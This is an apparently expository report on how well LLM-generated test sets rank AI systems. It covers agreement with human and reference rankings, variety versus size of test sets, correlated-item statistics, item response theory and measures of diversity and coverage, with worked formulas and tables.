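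Two studies found close agreement. *DR-Arena* (2026) generates research tasks from live web pages, and its ranking of six search systems matched the human ranking on 14 of 15 pairs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models graded mathematical proofs, and their results on synthetic and expert-labelled sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.89. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, did much worse on the synthetic set than on the expert-labelled one.

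The least favourable results come from software work. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five AI agents 16 hours to build a short, cheap test that would rank ten models as a long, expensive test does. They used two expensive tests: SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models carry out tasks on a command line. The agents wrote both the tasks and the scoring program. They could see how seven of the ten models had scored on the expensive tests and revise their own tests to match.

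Pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.40 to 0.69. Together, the ten generated tests ordered 232 of 435 pairs correctly, or 53%, barely better than guessing. Fitting a test to known models didn't reliably help it rank new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 14 of 20 pairs among the seven visible models, but only three of the 22 pairs that involved a hidden model.

These results show that agreement on chat can't be assumed to extend to other kinds of task. They don't directly contradict the chat results, because the reference rankings come from other tests instead of people, each generated test has only 40 to 65 tasks, and short questions may not capture what it takes to complete a long piece of work.

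### What agreement with a reference ranking proves

High agreement shows that a generated test can predict a particular human ranking of the systems compared, but not that the ranking is right. If Arena voters and a model judge both favour confident, well-formatted replies over correct ones, their rankings will agree because of this shared bias.

There may not be a single human ranking to match. According to *SlopBench* (2026), Garbacea and colleagues estimated separate rankings for 115 arena voters and found an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. Another way of calculating the individual rankings gave 0.43, so the lower figure may partly reflect noise. Even with a correlation of 0.43, people could still disagree considerably about which model is best.

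Expert judgments may be a more stable reference. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that a small set of expert judgments was substantially more robust than the crowdsourced platforms it examined.

A popular model may also not be the best one for a particular job. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well models predict the effects of real changes at companies. The Arena's ranking agreed with the test results on the order of 60% of 55 pairs of models, while ranking the models by price agreed on 67%. A generated chat test that reproduced the Arena's ranking perfectly would also have agreed on 60%.

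The people who would benefit most from generated tests have no reference ranking for their task, so they have to rely on agreement measured on other tasks. The evidence best supports doing so when the new task resembles chat and the systems differ widely in ability. For similar systems or an unfamiliar task, a modest number of human comparisons between those systems would be a more direct check.

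## Does variety matter more than the number of items?

Anyone building a test for a new task has to decide how many items to generate and how much to vary the requests. Pombal and colleagues tested both choices on English chat and concluded that variety matters more than size. A study of exam-style questions supports part of this conclusion but found a task in which size seems to matter more.

### Two experiments on English chat

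To test the effect of size, Pombal and colleagues ranked the 22 systems on sets of up to 500 items and compared each ranking with the Arena's. Pairwise accuracy rose steeply over the first 100 items, and the next 400 added only about 2.5 points. Accuracy on the full set was about 0.857, so it must have been about 0.83 with 100 items, roughly the same as for the five standard tests when averaged (0.827).

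Generating fewer items saves almost nothing when 500 cost $5, but a smaller set saves more during testing. Every item needs a reply from each system and a score for each reply, so testing 22 systems on 500 items requires 11,000 replies and 11,000 scores. Human checking costs even more. The specialists in the study by Islam and colleagues took 24 minutes per item, and at that pace 100 items take 40 hours and 500 take 200.

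To test variety, Pombal and colleagues built up the meta-prompt in steps. The simplest version specified only a topic. They then added the subtopic, and after that the other attributes: difficulty, style, writer, writing proficiency and length. The last version also asked the generator for a reference answer. They used sets of 100, 250 and 500 items.

Adding attributes raised pairwise accuracy by more than 6 points in the best case. If that gain applies to sets of 500 items, the topic-only set of that size scored below 0.80 and gave a worse ranking than 100 items with all the attributes.

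Asking the generator for a reference answer made little difference. This is unsurprising if the judge never receives the answer, as in the main chat tests, because the request can then only change how the generator writes the question.

The result fits what Yu and colleagues found in training, where varied examples worked as well as plain ones at 5% of the cost. But variety doesn't always help that much in training. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that adding styles and personas to requests that gave only a topic raised a small model's average test score only from 51.4 to 51.9.

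### How reliable are the two gains?

With 231 pairs of systems, the 6-point gain from attributes amounts to about 14 pairs, and the 2.5-point gain from increasing the test set from 100 to 500 items amounts to about six. One system moving six places in the ranking could produce the whole gain from the extra items. The gain from attributes would take more, such as two systems moving seven places each. Moves this large do happen, since Llama 3.1 70B dropped seven places.

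Pombal and colleagues mention no error bars or repeated draws for either experiment. They did generate English sets from three differently worded meta-prompts, which gives a rough idea of how much the result varies when the test is remade. Pairwise accuracy averaged 0.847 across these sets, with a standard deviation of 0.009, or about two pairs. A gain of 14 pairs is well outside that range. A gain of six is less certain, although extra items probably help at least a little.

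This estimate is limited because three versions are very few for measuring a spread, and sets of 100 items should vary more than sets of 500. The three versions also share the same systems and reference ranking, so we can't tell from their agreement how the gains would change with other systems or voters. Both experiments cover only English chat, and nobody knows whether the curve would level off at 100 items in Korean or in translation.

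The gain from attributes is also smaller than the 11-point gap between the best and worst judges, so a test writer who adds them but chooses a weak judge could easily get a worse ranking than before.

### Attributes change more than variety

The evidence that the attributes helped is stronger than the evidence that variety did. One of the attributes is difficulty, and 58% of the full set's requests were for items that are hard, very hard or arguably impossible to answer. A generator that receives only a topic may write mostly moderate questions that nearly every system handles well. The full set might rank systems better because it is harder, or because questions in the voice of a rushed teenager or a careful expert are more like those of Arena visitors than questions in the generator's default voice are.

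Pombal and colleagues added the last five attributes together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. A simple follow-up would hold difficulty at one level and vary the other attributes. If most of the gain remained, variety would be the more likely cause.

The experiment on size has a similar problem, because a larger set is usually more varied too. If all 81 topics are equally likely, 100 random draws should include about 58 of them, while 500 draws should include nearly all. The extra 2.5 points may therefore come partly from the added topics. But 100 draws will usually include every style, writer and difficulty at least once, so the smaller set already contains most of the variety those attributes offer.

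Even in the simplest version, the requests drew on the whole list of topics, so the comparison was between some variety and more variety. A single fixed prompt repeated 500 times might do much worse.

Pombal and colleagues expect that more attributes, or material from outside the generator, would improve the test further. This is plausible but untested, and any improvement probably depends on the choice of attributes. None of the 500 English items is a coding question, so adding an attribute for the kind of task could matter more than adding a nineteenth style.

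### More items kept helping on exam questions

Yuan and colleagues studied tests with stored answers. Their system, BenchMaker, has a model, usually GPT-4o mini, write questions from a short description of the skill to be tested, and includes methods for making them varied, correct and difficult. They gave 21 models both the generated tests and human-written tests of the same skills, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. They ran each experiment three times and published the averages.

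For size, they used a test of language understanding and compared it with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam collection MMLU.

| Number of items | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.898 | – |
| 250 | 0.940 | 0.042 |
| 375 | 0.961 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.969 | 0.008 |

Each extra 125 items helped at most half as much as the 125 before. Gains shrank in the chat experiment too, but here the improvement continued for longer. Yuan and colleagues advise choosing a size to suit the budget.

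The sets may also be much larger than they appear in the table. In their general setup, Yuan and colleagues generate 500 items per description, and they wrote a separate description for each of 13 MMLU-Pro subjects. If the table counts items per description, the smallest test has 1,625 items and the largest has 6,500.

Size alone is unlikely to explain why a test of 1,625 items gains so much from growing. At that size, chance should move a system's score by only about one percentage point, and the 21 models range from small, old ones such as Vicuna 7B to DeepSeek-V3. The added items probably differ in kind from the earlier ones. BenchMaker repeatedly shows the generator some of its hardest items so far and asks for a harder one, so difficulty rises steadily as the set grows. If the smaller sets contain the items written first, they are also easier, and some of the apparent benefit of size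 comes from difficulty.

The choice of measure may also explain part of the contrast with chat. Pearson correlation depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so it can keep improving after the ranking has stopped changing.

### Attributes helped most in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues also compared plain requests against AttrPrompt's random attributes on three tasks. The table shows the correlation with a human-written test for both methods and for the full BenchMaker system.

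| Task | Human-written test | Plain requests | With attributes | Full BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.654 | 0.747 | 0.931 |
| Language understanding | MMLU-Pro | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.969 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.946 |

Using attributes raised the correlation by 0.093 in mathematics but only by 0.023 and 0.014 in the other two tasks, partly because mathematics started lower and had more room to improve. But attributes also closed more of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation in mathematics (27%) than in language understanding (17%) or common sense (9%), so the lower start doesn't explain the whole difference.

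Language understanding is the only task for which estimates of both effects are available, and there size mattered more than attributes, the reverse of the chat result. Going from 125 to 500 items gained 0.071, about three times as much as adding attributes did. The comparison is rough because Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of size with the full BenchMaker system, which already uses attributes, and the effect of attributes with a much simpler system. Rising difficulty may also have inflated the effect of size. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to treat the chat result as a general rule.

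The most likely reason for the differences between tasks is that attributes don't always make the items more varied. Yuan and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of the items' meaning. In mathematics, attributes raised it from 0.621 to 0.672, slightly above the human-written test's 0.668. In language understanding it rose only from 0.726 to 0.735, and in common sense it fell slightly, from 0.660 to 0.658. The correlation also rose most in mathematics. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if variety itself was helping.

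Attributes add less to a request for exam questions in 13 different subjects, because that request already produces a fairly varied set. Repeated requests for algebra problems are more likely to produce the same few problems with new numbers. The kind of attribute also matters. Yuan and colleagues had the generator write as different personas, but this helped little with mathematics, perhaps because an equation is much the same whoever writes it.

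### When more of the same items can't help

Another result from Yuan and colleagues is stronger evidence against relying on size alone. They had GPT-4o reword the descriptions, generated a second test from the new wording and compared the models' scores on the two versions. For mathematics items generated from plain requests, the correlation between the versions was 0.989, but the same kind of test had a correlation of only 0.654 with the MATH benchmark.

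Two separately generated tests agreed almost perfectly with each other but only weakly with MATH, the human-written test. If the weak agreement came from having too few items, the two generated tests should also have disagreed with each other, so they must share a consistent difference from MATH. Generating more items in the same way would make the same misleading result more precise. Improving the result would require a different kind of item.

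Changing the kind of item can involve more than adding variety, though. The plain mathematics items also had many wrong stored answers and were easier than the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues addressed these problems one at a time, and the correlation with MATH rose at each stage.

| Methods in use | Correlation with MATH | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.654 | – |
| Variety methods | 0.780 | 0.126 |
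| Variety methods and answer checking | 0.851 | 0.071 |
| Variety methods, answer checking and difficulty methods | 0.931 | 0.080 |

Variety accounts for the largest single gain, at 45% of the total, even though the stored answers became slightly less reliable. The attributes may make a problem harder to write correctly. But better answers and harder questions together account for more than half of the improvement.

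These shares depend on the order of the stages, because the variety methods came first, when there was most room for improvement. Variety closed 36% of the distance that remained at its stage, answer checking 32% and the difficulty methods 54%. A different order might well have given different gains, because harder questions are of little use while many stored answers are wrong. The experiment shows that all three matter in mathematics, but not which matters most. Yuan and colleagues ran it only for mathematics, the task in which attributes helped most, so variety may account for a smaller share elsewhere.

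A test can also fail just because its questions are too easy. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares human-written questions with questions that several models generated from documents. One set, written by GPT-4.1-mini, was so easy that every system scored near 100%, and its correlation with the human-written questions was only 0.276. Adding more questions of that kind or choosing a wider range of topics would not have helped much.

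In the same work, questions from the larger GPT-4.1 were more alike than those from most other generators, yet they scored well for clarity, correctness and support from the source. Checks on individual items can't detect repetition across a set, since each question may be good on its own.

### How far the claim holds

The evidence favors variety over size only for English chat, when the systems differ widely in ability and the test set has at least 100 items. In that case, adding attributes improved the ranking more than adding items did. Below 100 items, size clearly matters a great deal. For exam questions, attributes helped substantially in one task out of three, and in the one task where Yuan and colleagues varied the size, the test sets kept improving as they grew.

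Few other studies change both the variety and the number of items. *Invent a Dataset* (2026) measures the variety and quality of generated sets at four sizes, up to 5,000 items, but a varied set of good items doesn't necessarily rank systems correctly. A more decisive experiment would generate tests at several sizes and levels of variety, hold the mix of difficulties constant and repeat every combination a few times. It would also need systems close in ability, because telling them apart may take many more than 100 items.

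To check whether a test set needs more items, a test writer can generate a varied set of 100, rank the systems, then generate another 100 in the same way and rank the systems again. If the rankings differ, more items will probably help. If they agree, more items of the same kind are unlikely to change much, and it is more useful to check answers, adjust the difficulty or add kinds of task that the set lacks.

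## Why would adding more items stop helping?

On English chat, rankings improved little after about the first 100 items. A likely reason is that adding items reduces the random error from which items happen to be chosen, but not the error from covering the wrong range of tasks or too narrow a range.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls a system's score on the test items its benchmark accuracy and its score on the whole population its generalized accuracy. People usually want to know the generalized accuracy, but they can only estimate it.

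Suppose a system would answer 70% of the population of items correctly. On 100 random items, it may well get 66 or 75 right. The typical size of this random error, called the standard error, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item scores and n is the number of items. Here s = √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, so the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 items and 2.0 points with 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so each new item helps less than the last, even in an ideal test.

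Suppose a chat test has no coding questions. As the test grows, its average score settles on the system's score for non-coding questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this "coverage error", a term from survey research.

### How similar items lower the effective number

Narrowness is usually a matter of degree. If a generator often writes the same few kinds of question, and a system happens to be good at them, that system will score above its true average on many items at once, so its item scores will be correlated.

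Suppose each of n item scores has variance s² and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n²:

variance of the mean = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

For independent items it would be s²/n. So n correlated items are as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

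When r is above zero, this number approaches 1/r as the test grows but never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 100 items count as | 500 items count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 0.005 | 67 | 143 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 46 | 50 |

A hundred varied items with r = 0.005 are therefore worth more than 500 similar ones with r = 0.02. These values of r are illustrative and don't come from any generated test. A correlation of 0.02 between two items is almost impossible to notice, but it matters in a test of 500 items because the test contains nearly 125,000 pairs.

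*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers from a model and gives the value of the nth answer as (1 − r)/[1 + (n − 1)r]². At r = 0.02, the 100th item adds about a ninth of an independent item, and the 500th adds less than a hundredth.

The variance can also be written as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. For the system that answers 70% correctly, the first term alone leaves an error of about 6.5 points at r = 0.02, however long the test is. The formula treats this shared error as random, as if the test writer had picked one kind of test from many possible kinds, but once the test exists, the error is fixed and in one direction.

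### Correlations in real test sets

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic set that fills templates with random values. Every test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulties, but the number of templates used to make the problems differed between tests. A small mathematics model answered them, and Qiu calculated how much its score varied from one draw to the next.

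| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 |

Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. In the test with ten templates, most pairs of problems come from different templates, so the average correlation over all pairs is only about 0.07, but that is enough to make the 100 problems count as about 13 independent problems. With 20 templates, doubling the test from 100 to 200 problems would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

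The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs from 12 software projects: typically about 0.04 within a project. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 when they were drawn from the whole set. Two bugs in one project evidently have less in common than two versions of one arithmetic problem. Adding items can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the items share.

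Questions on different topics can still have correlated results. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many independent patterns there are in models' passes and failures. The estimate was about 18 for 100 programming tasks that all used one software library, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven. Choosing the 100 tasks with the most similar results lowered it to about 10. Sha and Zhao conclude that tasks need to differ in their logical demands. If this holds for generated tests, a longer list of topics may add little when the questions still require the same reasoning.

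Their correlations can't go into the formula above, though, because they partly reflect real differences in ability. If strong systems pass most items and weak ones fail them, results on different items will be correlated across systems, as they should be on a good test. The r in the formula is only the correlation that remains after accounting for each system's true average.

### Clustered standard errors

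Items that share a passage, template or other source form a cluster. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such tests:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − m)(sⱼ − m).

Here m is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If a system tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

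The correction can increase the standard error a lot. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

For a generated test, the clusters might be source passages, topics or the older items that a generator reworded. But all the items may share one generator and one meta-prompt, which puts the whole test in a single cluster. In that case, the test's own data can't be used to estimate how a different generator would have changed the scores.

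One common method estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. In Qiu's results, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true score only 53% of the time for SWE-bench tasks from two projects, and never for tasks from one project. Checking for an error shared by the whole test requires outside material, such as items from another generator or from real users.

### Comparing systems on the same items

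A ranking depends on differences between systems, and some errors cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's. For example, if a test happens to contain easy items, all the systems score higher. Miller therefore recommends subtracting two systems' scores item by item and calculating the standard error of those differences.

If the item scores of both systems have variance s² and a correlation of c with each other, the variance of the average difference is

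2s²(1 − c)/n.

When two systems take separate tests, their scores are uncorrelated, so c is zero. On a shared test, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference between their scores. For example, if two systems score 70% and 73% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. On the same 500 items, with a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.0 points.

Pairing also removes part of the error caused by a narrow test. A set without difficult questions may raise every system's score by ten points and leave the ranking unchanged. Narrowness harms the ranking when it favours some systems over others, as when too much poetry favours a system that writes good verse, and adding more poetry items won't correct this. For rankings, r should therefore be the correlation between the item-by-item differences in systems' scores, which may be smaller than the correlation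 between the scores themselves.

### Which items give the most information

Items also differ in how much they reveal about a system. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places ability and difficulty on one scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises as ability passes the difficulty. The information from the item is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when difficulty equals ability, so that the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

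When an item's discrimination (a) is 1, it gives 0.25 units of information about a system that answers it correctly half the time. An item that the system answers correctly 98% of the time gives only 0.02, so it takes about 13 of these easy items to provide as much information as one well-matched item. A test of many systems needs a range of difficulties, because an item well matched to a weak system gives little information about a strong one.

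Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of existing test items from the results of 102 models. They then tested other models, each time choosing the item that gave the most information at the model's current estimated ability. On MMLU, this method did better than random selection with fifty times as many items. Its scores fluctuated less during training and better predicted rankings on another test of the same ability.

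In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath found that 28 well-chosen items from a set of 565 MMLU items ranked models almost as the full set did, with a Spearman correlation above 0.95. Random subsets of about that size averaged 0.78. This gap probably overstates the benefit of choosing items carefully, since the same models were used to choose the items and to check the ranking. For BBQ, a test of social biases, no small subset closely matched the full ranking, perhaps because the test covers several separate biases that don't fit on one scale.

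Both methods require results from many models, which a newly generated test doesn't have. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, warns that item estimates can be unstable when few models are available. A test writer can still try the items on a few weak and strong systems and replace most of the items that every system passes or every system fails.

### Other explanations for the plateau

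Similar items are only one possible cause of the plateau in the chat experiment. The curve would flatten even with independent items, because a few items are enough to correctly rank the pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. The table shows how often the better system would come out ahead if the item-by-item difference between two systems had a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale.

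| True gap between the systems | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 points | 69% | 87% |
| 0.01 points | 54% | 59% |

Noise in the reference ranking also limits agreement. If 30 of the 231 pairs are so close that their order in the Arena is random, a perfect test would still get about 15 of them wrong and reach a pairwise accuracy of only 0.935. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the Arena's votes can change which model comes first.

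The judge may also limit how much extra items help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments and found that each judge consistently favours some systems more than other judges do. With a single judge, extra items can't average out this preference. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. The problem almost disappeared when the judge compared pairs of replies instead of rating each one.

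Pombal and colleagues used one judge and a rating scale, so this limit could apply to their results. But when they had the judge compare replies instead, agreement with the Arena was slightly lower (0.827 and 0.844 in two versions, against 0.853 with ratings). This is some evidence that the rating scale isn't the main cause. The judge could still be a cause, because a judge can consistently favor different replies than voters do.

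The generated items may also require different skills from those that Arena visitors care about, or they may be so easy that they don't separate the better systems from one another. The judge and the reference ranking don't easily explain why the generated items did worse, because the Arena's own questions did better with both.

An experiment could distinguish these causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

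| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Draw several new sets at each size | Rankings vary between draws, but less as the sets grow |
| Items too similar | Keep 100 items but vary them more | Agreement with the reference ranking rises |
| Noise in the reference | Rank the systems separately from two halves of the human votes | The halves often disagree on the pairs that the test gets wrong |
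| The judge | Have people compare the replies to the generated items | Agreement rises without new items |
| Mismatch of skills | Use real users' questions, with human votes on the replies | Agreement rises only when the questions change |
| Ceiling on scores | Replace easy items with harder ones | The best systems' scores spread out |

A comparison of similar and varied items has to keep the mix of difficulties fixed, as Qiu shows with MATH-500, a mathematics test. The formula for correlated items roughly predicted how much scores would vary between draws, even though the draws differed only in their mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The variation was therefore not evidence that the items came from shared sources.

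### When the number of items matters

A large test is necessary when the systems are close. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent items needed to detect a true difference d with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²,

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences. With v = 1/9, detecting a difference of three points takes about 969 items. A difference of 1.5 points takes four times as many. (Miller derives v = 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the systems, but it corresponds to one third. At 0.5, v is 1/12 and about 727 items are enough.)

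If new items are expensive, collecting several answers to each question can help. In another of Miller's examples, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging reduces only the randomness in the answers, so it can't make up for having too few questions.

A test also needs many items if it reports scores for subgroups, because each of those scores uses only part of the test. The English chat set has only about six items per topic. Even with 25 items, a system that gets 80% right has a standard error of 8 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 64% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty in small tests, often dramatically. If the system gets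 all 25 right, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain.

Rare failures need the largest tests. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

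The bound is higher if the judge misses failures, doubling to about 6/n if it catches only half of them. Similar items also raise it. If 100 trials count as only 34, as in the earlier example, the bound rises from 3% to roughly 9%. The effective number is only a rough guide here because it describes averages. The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the test, so 3,000 safe replies in English don't establish a failure rate for Korean.

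## How is variety measured, and what do generated items miss?

Comparing 500 items by reading them is slow, so researchers calculate a test set's variety from the words in the items, from numerical representations of their meaning, or from which models pass and fail them. These measures can disagree. They also describe only the items in the set, so finding what is missing requires a list of what the set should contain, or material that the generator didn't write.

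### Counting words

The simplest measure is vocabulary size, the number of different words in the set. It rises with the amount of text, so long, repetitive items can have a larger vocabulary than short, varied ones. It also ignores how often each word occurs. Word entropy takes frequency into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is a word's share of all the words in the set, and the sum covers every different word. Suppose two texts each use four different words. If the four are equally common, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each, it is only 0.24 bits. An entropy of H bits is what 2ᴴ equally common words would give.

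Yuan and colleagues measure variety by entropy because item length distorts vocabulary size. If their figures are in bits, random attributes raised the entropy of their generated mathematics set from the equivalent of about 138 equally common words to about 313, compared with 262 for the human-written MATH. Attributes also raised entropy in language understanding and common sense, but the human-written sets still had higher entropy.

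Counting distinct words can overstate a test set's variety, because a generator that writes the same arithmetic problem about apples, violins and glaciers uses many different words but tests only one task.

### Distances between meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in space, so we can measure how far apart two items are. Some studies use straight-line distance and others use cosine similarity, which compares directions. When all the lists have length 1 as vectors, the two carry the same information:

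distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

Yuan and colleagues average the straight-line distance between all pairs of items, but an average can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a set consists of 250 copies each of two questions that are a distance of 1 apart. About half of the pairs are identical, with a distance of 0, so the average is about 0.5. A set of 500 different questions that are all 0.5 apart has about the same average.

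Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, use distances between close neighbours instead, which expose such copies. They treat the embeddings as samples from an unknown distribution p and define diversity as its differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. This is highest when the items spread evenly over the available space. They estimate it from ρ, the distance between an item and its k-th nearest neighbour. For a fixed k, number of items N and number of dimensions d, the estimate is

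a constant + (d/N) × Σ log ρ.

In ten dimensions, doubling every neighbour distance adds 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, to the estimate. In the set with 250 copies of each question, the neighbour distances are zero, so the estimate drops to minus infinity.

A related measure, novelty, compares a new set with an old one. For each new item, Garg and colleagues divide the distance to its k-th nearest old item by the distance to its k-th nearest new item. They average the logarithm of this ratio, multiply by d and correct for the sizes of the sets. Reworded copies of an old test have low novelty because they lie close to the originals.

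Neither measure requires model answers, so a test writer can calculate both before paying for any test runs. However, the results are only meaningful when compared between sets. Garg and colleagues first compress the embeddings to a few dimensions, which has to be done for all the sets together. When they measure diversity, they also sample the same number of items from each set, because the points in a larger set naturally lie closer together.

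The diversity measures mostly matched expectations on existing programming tests. A large collection of LeetCode problems was more diverse than MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The full set of problems from Codeforces, a competition site, was more diverse than its single-topic subsets, except for the mathematics subset.

Garg and colleagues then used embeddings to steer generation. GPT-4o wrote three new problems at a time, and a program kept the two least similar to the existing ones. This raised diversity but often made the problems easier. o4-mini solved 70% of the unfiltered problems based on MBPP and 77% of the filtered ones. Results for problems based on LeetCode were mixed. Garg and colleagues suggest that the generator has difficulty producing hard problems that aren't close to the originals. Their experiments compare difficulty and correctness but not model rankings, so they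 don't show whether a set with higher entropy ranks models better.

### Different wording, same behaviour

Here are three arithmetic items and the results of four imaginary systems.

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pencil costs $3. What do seven pencils cost? | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Seven lighthouses have three keepers each. How many keepers are there? | pass | pass | pass | fail |
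| A pencil costs $3, and every third pencil is free. What do seven pencils cost? | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The lighthouse question shares hardly any words with the first pencil question, and their embeddings would probably be far apart. But both require multiplying seven by three, and the same systems pass both, so a test with both questions compares these four systems no better than a test with one. The two pencil questions look almost alike, yet systems B and C pass one and fail the other.

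Yuan and colleagues measure such differences with behaviour diversity, which for two items is the share of systems that pass one and fail the other. It is 0 for the lighthouse question and the first pencil question, and 2/4 = 0.5 for the two pencil questions. They average it over all pairs of items, using the results of 21 models. In mathematics, attributes raised the other two measures but barely changed behaviour diversity.

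| Measure | Plain requests | With attributes | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | 7.105 | 8.292 | 8.032 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Behaviour diversity | 0.366 | 0.364 | 0.363 |

It also barely changed in the other tasks, going from 0.394 to 0.390 in language understanding and from 0.384 to 0.392 in common sense. Yuan and colleagues conclude that surface variety alone doesn't make a test better at distinguishing how models behave.

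This is plausible, as the lighthouse shows, but their measure can't establish it. If a model passes a share p of the items, the chance that it passes one of two randomly picked items and fails the other is about 2p(1 − p). The behaviour diversity of the whole test is the average of this chance over the models, so it depends only on how many items each model passes, not on which ones.

For example, suppose two models take a four-item test and each passes two items. If they pass the same two, the items have only two patterns of results, both models passing or both failing. If only one item is passed by both, all four items have different patterns. The average distance between items is 2/3 in both cases.

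The nearly constant figure in mathematics therefore mainly shows that attributes left the models' accuracies about as far from 50% as before. The items could have differed more in which models failed them without changing the measure. The scores did agree better with those on MATH, which is a useful improvement. The full BenchMaker system raised behaviour diversity to 0.407, but harder questions alone could have caused this by bringing the accuracies closer to 50%.

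A better measure would check whether models fail both items in a pair more often than their overall accuracies predict. Like item response theory, it would need results from many models.

### How much of the list do 500 items reach?

Coverage is easier to calculate, because the attribute lists define what the set is supposed to contain. If c combinations are equally likely, n random draws reach an average of

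c × [1 − (1 − 1/c)ⁿ]

of them. The English chat test by Pombal and colleagues has 500 items and 569 pairs of topic and subtopic, which gives 569 × (1 − 0.415), or about 333 pairs. The table shows the same calculation for other combinations of their attributes.

| Attributes | Combinations | Average items per combination | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, style | 90 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| Style, writer | 216 | 2.3 | 90% |
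| Topic, subtopic | 569 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Difficulty, style, writer | 1,080 | 0.5 | 37% |
| Difficulty, style, writer, proficiency | 4,320 | 0.1 | 11% |

The 90 combinations of difficulty and style have five or six items each on average, but by chance seven or eight of them should have two or fewer. When the combinations also include the writer, almost two thirds have no items.

These gaps probably do little harm to an overall ranking. If a system handles rushed messages badly, the test will reveal it even without a rushed message from every kind of writer at every difficulty. The gaps matter when a weakness appears only in a particular combination, such as very hard questions in a child's voice. A test of 500 random items provides almost no evidence about most such combinations.

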